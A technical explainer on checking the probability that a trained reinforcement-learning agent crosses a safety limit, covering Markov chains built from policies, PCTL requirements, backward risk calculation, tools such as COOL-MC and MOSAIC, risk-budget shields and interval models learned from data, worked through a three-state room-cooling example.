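# Checking the Probability That a Trained Agent Violates a Safety Limit, Using a Learned Model of Its Environment

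## What it means to check that a trained agent rarely crosses a limit

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it learns to pick actions that score well. Engineers have used the method to control robots, drones and the cooling of large buildings. An agent that scores well can still behave unsafely. For example, an agent that saves energy on average may occasionally let a room overheat, and the people responsible for the room will want to know how often.

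If they have a probabilistic model of the environment, they don't have to wait for the room to overheat. They can put the trained agent into the model and compute, or estimate by simulation, the chance that the agent crosses the limit within a given time. Computer scientists call this computation probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes it as checking whether the probability that a model satisfies a stated property is above or below a threshold.

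Cooling is a good running example because trained agents have controlled real cooling systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that controlled the chillers at two sites, a university and a commercial building. Every five minutes, the agent received 50 sensor values, such as temperatures and water flow rates, and chose 12 settings for the equipment. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. It cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, and it had to respect 24 limits on sensor readings.

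### From a policy to a Markov chain

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. For safety work, the MDP also needs labels, which mark the states where a statement such as "over the limit", "collision" or "red light" is true. An engineer can then define "unsafe" by combining labels. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives the example of a car that must not collide and must stop whenever the light is red.

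An MDP alone has no crossing probability, since the outcome depends on which actions someone takes. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action, settles that. Some policies always take the same action in a given state. Others choose at random, with fixed probabilities. In either case the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has only states and the probabilities of moving between them. Each of those probabilities is a weighted average over the actions:

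P(s → s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment then moves to s′. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example with four states. In state A, the policy takes the action "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to B with probability 0.2. No other action the policy takes in A leads to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

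The policy may be a very large neural network, but it affects the chain only through the probability it gives each action in each state. Gross and Spieker can therefore check networks of any size, if there are finitely many states and actions.

They also need the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The policy may not use memory either. Real sensor readings seldom meet this condition exactly, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their 50 readings do not necessarily meet it. For example, a building whose walls have absorbed heat all afternoon can show the same readings as one whose walls are cool, but the two will behave differently an hour later.

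### The requirement and its three numbers

A requirement on the cooling agent might run: the chance of exceeding the temperature limit in the next 24 hours is at most 2%. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements of this kind, has a compact notation for it. With one step per hour, it becomes

P≤0.02 [F≤24 unsafe]

F stands for "eventually" or "in the future", and its bound is a number of steps. So the part in brackets means "the system reaches an unsafe state within 24 steps", and the part in front means "the probability of this is at most 0.02". The general form is P≤p [F≤n unsafe].

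Such a requirement depends on three numbers, which someone has to choose because they can't be derived mathematically. The first is the limit, in degrees, which is part of the definition of "unsafe" and so does not appear in the formula. The second is the horizon n, the number of steps over which the requirement applies. It depends on the length of a step, so with five-minute readings, 24 hours is 288 steps. The third is the tolerated probability p.

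*The P operator*, a manual page for the widely used model checker PRISM, describes two forms of the query. The form above, with P≤0.02, returns yes or no. Writing P=? instead returns the probability itself, which is usually more informative, since an agent at 1.99% and an agent at 0.01% both pass the first check. The manual also warns that on an MDP, if the policy isn't fixed, the bound must hold for every possible policy. Gross and Spieker compared results with and without a fixed policy on a small game in which an agent dodges two moving obstacles. The probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84 under the trained policy and 1 when the policy was left out. The second figure is the highest probability that any policy could produce, so it is of little use for assessing one particular agent.

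Some authors state the same requirement as a minimum probability of staying safe. Goodall and Belardinelli define "Δ-bounded safety" as a probability of at least 1 − Δ that every state over the next n steps is safe. With Δ = 0.02 and n = 24, this is equivalent to the cooling requirement, because an agent with at most a 2% chance of crossing the limit has at least a 98% chance of staying within it.

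A tolerated probability of crossing the limit has to be stated with a time horizon. If the chance of a crossing is 1% each day, independently of all other days, the chance of a whole year without one is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%, so the chance of at least one is about 97%. To keep the risk over a full year at 2%, the daily risk would have to be about 0.0055%, or roughly one day in 18,000. These figures depend on the days being independent. If instead one building in a hundred has a faulty valve and overheats every day, while the other 99 never do, a building picked at random has a 1% risk of overheating over a day and the same 1% risk over a year.

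### Average cost and zero violations

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning instead assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour and caps the expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this requirement is popular because the expected total cost has the same mathematical structure as the expected total reward, so the training methods carry over. A cap on expected cost is not equivalent to a cap on the probability of a violation, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they write out both requirements.

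Limiting the probability of a violation is different from limiting the expected time in violation. Suppose controller A goes over the limit on one day in fifty, for one hour each time, and controller B goes over on one day in a thousand, for twenty hours each time. Both average 0.02 over-limit hours per day, so any cap on expected hours passes both or fails both. A cap on the daily probability of crossing can separate them, because that probability is 2% for A and 0.1% for B. But probability is not always the better thing to limit, since an operator who worries about equipment overheating for twenty hours may well prefer A.

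There is a one-way link between the two. Every day with a crossing adds at least one hour to the count of unsafe hours, and so

P(at least one unsafe hour) ≤ E(number of unsafe hours).

If the expected number of unsafe hours per day is at most 0.02, the chance of crossing the limit on a given day is at most 2%. Wachi and colleagues note that researchers limit the expected hours instead of the probability because training directly under a cap on the probability is hard. This substitute can be much too strict. A controller that crosses the limit on 1% of days and stays over it for five hours each time averages 0.05 unsafe hours per day and fails, although its chance of crossing is half of what the requirement allows. The substitute is mostly unnecessary for checking a finished agent, because computing the probability for one fixed policy is far easier than searching for the best policy that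 satisfies a bound on it.

Damage can also vary widely between episodes even when its average stays within a cap. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent may go left as often as it likes, collecting one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, before it goes right and stops. If expected damage is capped at c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at every turn. With a cap of five, that probability is 5/6, and the policy meets the cap exactly but has a (5/6)^11, or about 13%, chance of eleven or more units of damage in one episode.

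The opposite extreme is to demand zero violations, written Δ = 0 in Goodall and Belardinelli's notation. The agent then fails if any possible sequence of events leads to an unsafe state within the horizon, even one with a probability of one in a billion. Few physical systems could pass. At their two sites, Luo and colleagues found that operators could live with small violations, but it was very hard to get anyone to put a penalty value on them, and impossible to guarantee a strict limit on future readings. A requirement with a tolerated probability suits that situation better, because the operator chooses a percentage and a length of time, which a building manager can understand and debate.

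A penalty in the reward is a looser constraint than any of these. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a commercial data centre with a penalty that grew as the air in front of the servers approached and passed a temperature threshold. The agent then ran for 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, without a violation. This record is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the daily risk is below 2%. An agent with a daily risk of exactly 2%, independent from day to day, would have about a 19% chance of running for 83 days without a violation. Estimating the probability of a rare event by counting takes a long time, which is much of the reason to compute it in a model.

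### The cooling example

The sections that follow return to one deliberately small example. A trained controller cools a room, and once an hour the room is in one of three states: normal, warm or over-limit. The policy is already fixed, so the model is a Markov chain:

| State now | Normal next hour | Warm next hour | Over-limit next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Warm | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
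| Over-limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The room starts in the normal state, and the requirement is P≤0.02 [F≤24 over-limit].

The last row of the table makes the over-limit state absorbing, meaning that the chain never leaves it. Real rooms do cool down again, but the requirement is only about whether the room ever crosses the limit. With an absorbing state, the chance of being in that state at hour 24 equals the chance of having crossed the limit at any time up to then.

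The controller cannot meet a requirement of zero violations, because the room can go from normal to warm and from warm to over-limit in two hours, with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Checking whether it meets the 2% requirement takes the calculation in the next section. The answer will hold only for this policy, since every number in the first two rows may change if the operators retrain the controller.

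### Where the model comes from

The table above is made up. For a real system, someone has to supply the probabilities, usually in one of three ways.

Engineers can write the model by hand. Volk and colleagues do this for a children's board game in which players try to gather all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Their model has 90 states for a reduced version of the game and around 22,500 for the full one, and every probability in it is known because a fair die lands on each face one time in six. Buildings are harder to model by hand. According to Luo and colleagues, physics-based models of a building's cooling load are possible but take substantial effort, which is hard to justify for an older building that lacks one. Zhan and colleagues hold that even carefully calibrated simulators of data centres differ greatly from the real sites.

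The agent's own training can also produce the model, which is convenient. Some training methods learn a world model, a network that predicts what happens next given an action, and train the agent on its predictions. Goodall and Belardinelli use one such method, DreamerV3, which learns from camera images, and sample possible futures from its world model to estimate the chance of a violation. But a model learned this way is likely to be accurate only where the agent has gathered experience, and an agent that behaves well has little experience of the states near a violation.

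A third option is to fit a Markov chain to records of the agent's past behaviour. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2025) does this for household agents that run on language models and for self-driving cars. It sorts each recorded moment into one of a small number of states and counts how often each state follows another. In one household example, the records contain 184 moves out of the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", and 31 of them led to the stove being on, so the chain gives that transition a probability of 31/184, or about 17%. The chain already reflects the agent's policy, so building it requires no access to the agent's network. However, it cannot show what a different policy would have done, so a retrained agent needs fresh records.

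### Three sources of error

If the check estimates the chance of overheating at below 2%, three separate errors can make that estimate differ from the real chance.

The first kind of error, from calculation or sampling, is the difference between the reported figure and the true probability inside the model. An exact solver keeps this error within a small numerical tolerance. An estimate from a few hundred simulated days can be off by much more, but simulating more days reduces the error.

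The learned model also introduces error, because its probabilities differ from those of the environment in which the agent trained. More simulation does not reduce this error, since it only makes the estimate more precise for the wrong model. More data from the training environment may reduce it. Goodall and Belardinelli treat model error separately from sampling error, with one theorem for sampling from the true environment and another for sampling from a learned approximation of it.

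Finally, the training environment may differ from the one where the agent is deployed. For example, an agent trained in spring may still be running in August, and even a perfect model of the spring environment would not reveal this difference.

At worst the three errors add up:

|reported figure − real risk| ≤ calculation or sampling error + model error + training–deployment mismatch

If someone could show that the right-hand side is at most half a percentage point, any reported figure up to 1.5% would establish that the agent meets the 2% requirement. Without a bound on all three terms, the reported figure applies only to the learned model.

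Bounding the model error requires a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A common one is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities. It suits safety checks because "the room crosses the limit within 24 hours" is an event. If two models' distributions over whole 24-hour histories are within 0.005 of each other, the probabilities they assign to crossing the limit differ by at most half a percentage point.

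For a single hour, starting from the warm state, a true and a learned distribution might look like this:

- True: normal 0.70, warm 0.29, over-limit 0.01
- Learned: normal 0.70, warm 0.295, over-limit 0.005

The total variation distance is (0 + 0.005 + 0.005) / 2 = 0.005. The model is accurate by most standards, but it gives the only outcome in the table that leads to a violation half its true probability.

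## Computing the probability when the environment's model is known

The probability that the room overheats within 24 hours is a sum over all the ways the day could go. This sum is long even for the three-state cooling model, because a room that can be normal or warm in each hour has 2²⁴ possible histories, about 17 million, not counting those in which it overheats. Model checkers avoid the long sum by working backwards from the end of the day.

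### The backward calculation

With no time left, a room that is within its limit can no longer cross it, so the risk is zero. With one hour left, the risk is the chance that the next hour brings a crossing. In general, the risk with k hours left is the average, over the possible next states, of the risk with k − 1 hours left. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as three cases. Let rₖ(s) be the chance of reaching an unsafe state within k steps, starting from state s. Then:

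- rₖ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe
- r₀(s) = 0 if s is safe
- rₖ(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · rₖ₋₁(s′) otherwise, where the sum runs over all next states s′

The third line assumes the Markov property. If the risk from a warm room depended on how the room became warm, the single number rₖ₋₁(warm) could not represent that risk.

For the cooling controller, the rule gives two equations:

rₖ(normal) = 0.95 · rₖ₋₁(normal) + 0.05 · rₖ₋₁(warm)

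rₖ(warm) = 0.70 · rₖ₋₁(normal) + 0.29 · rₖ₋₁(warm) + 0.01

With one hour left, the risk is 0 from the normal state and 1% from the warm state. With two hours left, it is 0.05 × 1% = 0.05% from normal and 0.29 × 1% + 1% = 1.29% from warm. Further rounds give:

| Hours left | Risk from normal | Risk from warm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1.29% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 1.41% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 1.62% |
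| 12 | 0.70% | 2.01% |
| 24 | 1.48% | 2.78% |

The room starts in the normal state, so its risk over 24 hours is about 1.5% and the controller meets the 2% requirement. The calculation takes 24 rounds of four multiplications. If the room starts warm instead, the risk is 2.8% and the same controller fails the requirement. Even from a normal start, extending the horizon to 32 hours raises the risk to just over 2%.

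The amount of work is roughly the number of steps times the number of transitions in the model, so an ordinary computer can handle millions of transitions.

Many published checks drop the horizon and compute the probability that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state. For the cooling controller, this probability is 1, because the room keeps becoming warm and every warm hour carries a 1% chance of a crossing. A program can still repeat the backward rule until the numbers settle, a procedure called value iteration, but the numbers approach the true risk from below. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that value iteration therefore gives only a lower bound, and possibly a poor one if it stops early. For a safety check, underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it. They use a variant, interval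 iteration, that also approaches the risk from above.

### Querying a neural policy state by state

The cooling table already contained the controller's choices, but when the policy is a neural network, it must first be combined with the model of the environment. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for environments written in PRISM's modelling language.

COOL-MC passes the initial state to the network, which returns an action. It looks up which states can follow that action, and with what probabilities, and adds them to a Markov chain. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It then passes the finished chain to the model checker Storm, which computes the probability.

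The chain includes only the states that the policy can reach. In one benchmark, a taxi carries passengers and must not run out of fuel. The full model has 8,576 states, but the trained taxi can reach only 252 of them. COOL-MC built the chain in under five seconds and calculated that the taxi completes two jobs with probability 1 and never runs out of fuel.

Fixing the policy shrinks the model much less when the environment moves by itself. In another benchmark, an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, and the obstacles can end up almost anywhere whatever the agent does. The agent and obstacles can be arranged in 100³ = 1,000,000 ways, and the chain contained all of them, compared with about 1.08 million states in the full model. But fixing the policy cut the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which let Storm finish on a laptop whose 8 GB of memory the full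 model had exhausted. The chain for the 11 × 11 grid had 1.77 million states and took 65 minutes to build and five minutes to check. For the 12 × 12 grid, building a chain of almost three million states took 110 minutes, and then the check failed.

For policies that choose actions at random, the 2022 tool followed only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker later included every action that the policy takes with a probability above zero, and compared the two methods on three games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and in Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while dodging falling objects. The third is the earlier obstacle game on a smaller grid.

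| Question | Most probable action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken get across? | 70% (123 states, 2.5 seconds) | 70% (496 states, 11 seconds) |
| Obstacles: is there a collision within 100 steps? | 84% (625 states, 1.5 seconds) | 84% (15,625 states, 22 minutes) |
| Crazy Climber: is there ever a collision? | 0% (8,192 states, 2.4 minutes) | 100% (40,960 states, 22 minutes) |

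The shortcut lost no accuracy in the first two games, but in the third, Crazy Climber, it reported perfect safety for a policy that is certain to collide. The Crazy Climber probability covers an unlimited number of steps, so even a policy whose most probable action is always safe will eventually collide if it makes a dangerous move once in ten thousand steps. Because a 100% collision probability is the same whether the collision comes after ten steps or a million, it would have been more useful to compute the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps.

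The correct column depends on how the operators run the agent. If they switch off the randomness after training, so that the agent always takes its most probable action, the check that takes less computation is correct. If they leave the randomness on, they need the check that takes more.

Building the chains took almost all of the time in the table, and Storm's calculation took a negligible share. For Crazy Climber, building and checking the full model without any policy took 0.4 seconds.

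### Recent uses of the method

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a later paper on the same tool, studies a problem closer to engineering, the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The policy is a network with four layers of 512 neurons. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year, the policy chooses to do nothing, make minor repairs, make major repairs, or replace the bridge, for each of the three, within a budget that refills every four years.

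The full model has 156,579 states and 51 million transitions. Under the trained policy, 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions remained, and the whole check took 51 seconds. The probability that some bridge fails within the 20 years was 3.55%, and the probability that some bridge becomes critical was 11.9%. An ideal policy would reduce both to zero, so the trained policy could be improved.

Once the chain is built automatically, variations on the question take little work to check. Gross rounded the first bridge's rating to three levels before passing it to the network, and the failure probability barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%. In the model, this policy would therefore do as well with much cruder inspections of that bridge. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to medical treatment.

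The share of states in which a policy chooses an optimal action can be a poor guide to the probability that it meets a requirement. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) shows this in experiments where large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, without any training, and COOL-MC checked the results. One requirement was that a taxi complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. After a round of corrections, one network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. A few bad decisions can cause this if every trip passes through one of them. On a simpler taxi task, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect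 the outcome.

All of these checks require a policy without memory. In principle an engineer can add the memory to the state, but a recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of continuous numbers. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods that divide this memory into discrete pieces scale exponentially with its dimension, so they work only for small networks.

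### Continuous states

COOL-MC has to visit states one at a time, which is impossible when a state is a temperature or an angle that can take any value in a range. Bacci and Parker designed MOSAIC for such cases. They tested it on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The physics is known and deterministic, and the randomness comes from a faulty motor that carries out each command twice with probability 0.2.

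The backward calculation would still work for a single starting position, since each step has only two possible outcomes. But the requirement should hold for every starting position in some range, and there are infinitely many. MOSAIC therefore works with boxes of states, such as all states with a pole angle between two given values and a speed between two others.

The network may choose different actions at different points in a box, so MOSAIC computes upper and lower limits on the network's output over the whole box. If these limits show that the network takes the same action everywhere in the box, MOSAIC keeps the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way. For each resulting box, it then uses interval arithmetic to compute a new box guaranteed to contain every state that could follow one step later. Repeating this up to the horizon yields a finite model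 whose states are boxes.

The finite model is an MDP because the box alone does not determine which of its pieces contains the real state. The model checker always uses the worst piece, so the probability it computes is an upper bound on the real risk for every starting position in the box.

The method takes a lot of computation. With a horizon of seven steps, it used up to about 225,000 boxes and 50 minutes for the pendulum, and about 75,000 boxes and 30 minutes for the cart. By comparison, a cooling agent that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps in a day.

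*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random. The probability of an action varies across a region, so the method records a range for it. This produces an interval MDP, a model whose transition probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. The ranges come from grouping states together, not from a shortage of data. The regions can also be octagons or other shapes, which often fit the policy's behaviour better than rectangles.

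In one experiment, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The gap starts at 3 to 10 metres and the following car's speed at 26 to 32 metres per second. The policy can speed up or slow down, and it fails if its car catches up with and passes the position of the one in front within seven steps. The upper bound on that risk depended heavily on the settings of the method:

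| Shape of regions | Widest range allowed for an action's probability | Merging of regions | Upper bound on risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.50 | yes | 62% | 29 minutes |
| Octagons | 0.50 | yes | 12% | 30 minutes |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 8.4% | 85 minutes |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 4.0% | 176 minutes |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 3.1% | 152 minutes |

Every row describes the same policy and the same two cars, so the real risk is at most 3.1%, and nearly all of the 62% in the first row is overestimation.

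Some of the slack comes from wide ranges, since the checker assumes the most dangerous probability in each range at every step. More comes from the regions, which have to enclose every state that could follow and so usually enclose some that could not. If any part of a region touches the unsafe area, the method counts the whole region as unsafe. Merging a region into a larger one from an earlier step saves time but adds slack. In a task where a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, the method gave a bound of 63% with merged rectangles, but with octagons it proved that the policy never fails.

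Both methods give only upper bounds, and Bacci and Parker leave lower bounds to future work. An upper bound can prove that a policy meets a requirement but not that it violates one. The best bound in the table, 3.1%, doesn't show whether the policy meets a 2% requirement, because its real risk could be 3% or zero. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the coarseness of such bounds as the main challenge for methods that work with regions.

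Proving that a policy fails the requirement can be easier than proving that it meets it. With two actions and seven steps, a single starting position leads to at most 2⁷ = 128 sequences of events, and a computer can exactly add up the probabilities of those that violate the limit. If the total exceeds 2% for any starting position, the policy fails. But a search that finds no such position doesn't rule out one among the positions it didn't try.

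COOL-MC needs a finite list of states but works with a network of any size, because it treats the network as a black box. Bacci and Parker's methods handle continuous states, but they have to analyse the network itself, and the networks in their experiments had only two or three hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

### Shields with a risk allowance

The calculation described so far evaluates a finished policy. It can also be used in a shield, a component that checks each action while the agent runs and blocks or replaces it if the risk is too high.

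Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common way to build one. For each state, a model checker computes the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from there. The risk of an action a in state s, with h steps left, is then

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1),

which is the risk if the agent takes this one action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows every action whose risk is below a threshold. If there is no such action, it allows only the safest one.

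The weakness of this method is that it assumes the agent will behave as safely as possible after taking the action, which the agent need not do. Suppose the cooling agent could run the room with no risk, but every hour it can also save energy with an action that has a 1.9% chance of overheating the room. The action passes a 2% threshold each time, but an agent that takes it every hour overheats the room on about 37% of days. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that an earlier shield of this kind, which Rieder and colleagues follow, can violate the safety requirement in practice.

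Their own shield keeps an account. It adds a number q to the state, which is the risk the agent may still run from that point on. At the start, q equals the tolerated probability p. Along with each action, the agent chooses an allowance q′ for every state that could come next, subject to two rules:

- Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q, so the average of the new allowances may not exceed the present one
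- q′(s′) must be at least the computed minimum risk from s′, so the agent never promises more safety than it can deliver

In the cooling example, suppose the room is normal and the allowance for the rest of the day is 2%. In the next hour, the room stays normal with probability 0.95 and becomes warm with probability 0.05. The agent could continue with an allowance of 1.5% in the first case and 11.5% in the second, since 0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 11.5% = 2%. This split allows more risk when the room is warm, which is when the agent needs it.

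The guarantee follows from the backward calculation. With no steps left, the risk in a safe state is zero, which is within any allowance. In an unsafe state the minimum risk is 1, so the allowance must also be 1. If the risk with k − 1 steps left never exceeds the allowance, the risk with k steps left is an average of risks that are each within their allowances, and the first rule keeps that average at or below q. The risk at the start is therefore at most p for a run of any length.

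This argument holds however good or bad the policy is. It applies even to an untrained agent that acts at random among the permitted choices, so it covers training as well as later use. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, as the computed minimum risks become more accurate, the best reward under the shield approaches the best that any policy could earn while meeting the requirement, provided that some policy can meet it by some margin.

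The shield was tested in six small environments, with tolerated probabilities between 0.1% and 5%. Most were grids with 81 to 900 states, in which the agent had to avoid bombs or lava. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit in all six, both during and after training. Two standard methods that cap the average cost also seemed to learn to stay within the limit, but they earned much less reward.

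The shield slowed learning slightly in most environments and considerably in the two where the agent had to get past lava. There, an unshielded agent quickly learned to walk straight ahead, while the shielded one had to discover a longer, safer path. The shield used the correct model of the environment in all of these tests, so they don't show how it would perform with a wrong one.

The shield needs a model only of what affects safety. In Pac-Man, for example, the risk calculation can leave out the coins, because they have no effect on whether the ghost catches the agent. Each coin can be present or absent, so each one included would double the number of states.

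### Model size and hand-written probabilities

The number of states limits all of these methods. Each variable added to the model multiplies that number. Enlarging the obstacle grid from 10 × 10 to 12 × 12 cells almost tripled the number of states, and Storm could not handle the larger model. The cooling agent of Luo and colleagues received 50 sensor values. Rounding each to ten levels would give 10⁵⁰ combinations, which no computer could list. Even if a policy visited only a tiny fraction of them, there would still be far too many.

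More recent applications have not raised this limit. The 2026 bridge chain has 27,856 states and the largest taxi model has 16,496, compared with 1.77 million in the 2022 benchmark. Other recent work tries to avoid needing a complete model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the risk of a whole sequence of actions. *ProSh* (2025) also relies on a learned estimate, so its guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy.

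The other limit is that the model may be wrong. Engineers who write the cooling table by hand must estimate how often a warm room overheats within the hour. If they estimate 1%, the risk over 24 hours is 1.5% and the controller passes. If they estimate 2%, and lower the chance of staying warm to 28%, the risk is 2.9% and the controller fails. The calculation is exact in both cases, but it can't show which estimate is right.

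The bridge study's figure of 3.55% is exact only for an invented set of bridges. Gross took the deterioration rates for the middle ratings from an earlier study of bridge cables, made up the rest, and advises caution about the absolute figures. The model also assumes that the policy always receives each bridge's true condition, although trained inspectors can differ by several points when they rate the same component.

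A hand-written model can also leave out situations that matter. In the experiments with language models, six taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks on a model with three jobs. Four of them completed all three with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Those two made their mistakes in states after the second job, where the first model ended.

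Most work on shielding assumes that the safety-relevant probabilities are known, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. The probabilities can be estimated from data, but the estimates have errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which shields that treated such estimates as exact let the agent violate its safety requirement.

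## Learning a finite model from experience and bounding its error

When the probabilities in a model are unknown, engineers can estimate them by counting transitions, as ProbGuard does for household agents. If operators log the state of the cooled room every hour, and 15 of 1,500 warm hours were followed immediately by the over-limit state, the estimate for that transition is 1%. Engineers can estimate the other entries in the table from the same log.

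Putting these fractions into the backward calculation gives a single figure for the daily risk but no estimate of its error. The 15 crossings could easily have been 10 or 20. Engineers usually handle this by keeping a range around each fraction, which turns the model into an interval MDP. Unlike the ranges in Bacci and Parker's work, these come from a shortage of data, so more data narrows them.

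### From counts to ranges

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute the ranges with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent observations. If a state and action occur N times in the records, each estimated probability gets a margin of

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

on either side, and the true probability lies outside this range with a chance of at most δ. For 1,500 warm hours and δ = 5%, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points. The range for the crossing probability therefore runs from 0 to 4.5%, since a probability can't be negative.

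A safety check needs all the ranges to be right at once. Galesloot and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among the transitions, so that if 1,000 ranges each have a 0.005% chance of being wrong, there is at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong. This requires relatively few extra visits because δ appears inside a logarithm. For the same margin, a model with a million transitions needs less than five times as many visits to each state as a model with one transition.

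To check several policies on the same model, engineers have to count the outcomes of each action separately.

### The worst case within the ranges

The backward calculation needs only one change. At every step, it uses the least favourable probabilities that the ranges permit:

rₖ(s) = max Σ P(s → s′) · rₖ₋₁(s′)

The maximum is over all choices of P(s → s′) that lie within their ranges and add up to 1. It can be found by first giving each possible next state the lower limit of its range. The remaining probability goes to the riskiest next state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the second riskiest, and so on.

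Suppose every uncertain entry in the cooling table has a margin of 0.005. From the warm state, the lower limits are 0.695 for normal, 0.285 for warm and 0.005 for over-limit. They add up to 0.985, which leaves 0.015 to distribute. The worst case adds 0.010 to over-limit, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.015, and the remaining 0.005 to warm, which brings it to 0.29. From the normal state, the worst case is a 0.055 probability of becoming warm.

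With one hour left, the worst-case risk from a warm room is 1.5%. With two hours left, it is 1.5% + 0.29 × 1.5%, or about 1.9%. After 24 rounds, the worst-case risk from a normal room is 2.4%. The same procedure with the most favourable probabilities gives 0.7%. The 2% requirement lies between these two values, so we can't tell from these ranges whether the controller meets it.

The recursion can use different probabilities at every step, although the real ones are fixed, and this can make the result too pessimistic. Letting the probabilities vary makes no difference for the cooling controller, because the worst-case probabilities are the same every hour.

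If the policy isn't fixed, the recursion also needs a choice of action in each state. Galesloot and colleagues choose the action with the best worst case. The model checkers PRISM and Storm can do this calculation for interval MDPs.

### Transitions that nobody has seen

Estimating a probability by counting is most dangerous when the count is zero. Suppose the log covers only 100 warm hours. If the true crossing probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of those hours led to a crossing. The estimated probability is then 0, and the learned model contains no route to the over-limit state. A more defensible range for the crossing probability is 0 to about 3%, since at 3% there would have been a 95% chance of seeing at least one crossing. The corresponding range for the 24-hour risk is 0 to 4.3%.

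If the log contains no data from some state, such as when the backup chiller is running, every transition probability from that state must be given the full range from 0 to 1, because any narrower range would be an assumption. The worst-case recursion then treats the state as certain to lead to overheating. If the room enters that state on one day in 200, this can add half a percentage point to the daily risk.

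Prior knowledge of which transitions are possible can greatly reduce the worst-case risk. If engineers know that the backup chiller can leave the room only normal or warm an hour later, the worst case is a warm room, with a risk of a few per cent instead of 100%. Galesloot and colleagues assume such knowledge for every state. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) do the same in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. They start with a probability range of 0.0001 to 0.9999 for each uncertain transition and exactly 0 for each impossible one. The guarantee then depends on the engineers being right about which transitions are impossible.

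Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. Their algorithm computes a lower bound on the probability of each transition it has seen. For each action in a state, these bounds add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability could lead anywhere. The algorithm gets an upper bound on the probability of reaching a target by assuming that all of the remaining probability leads there, and a lower bound by assuming that none of it does.

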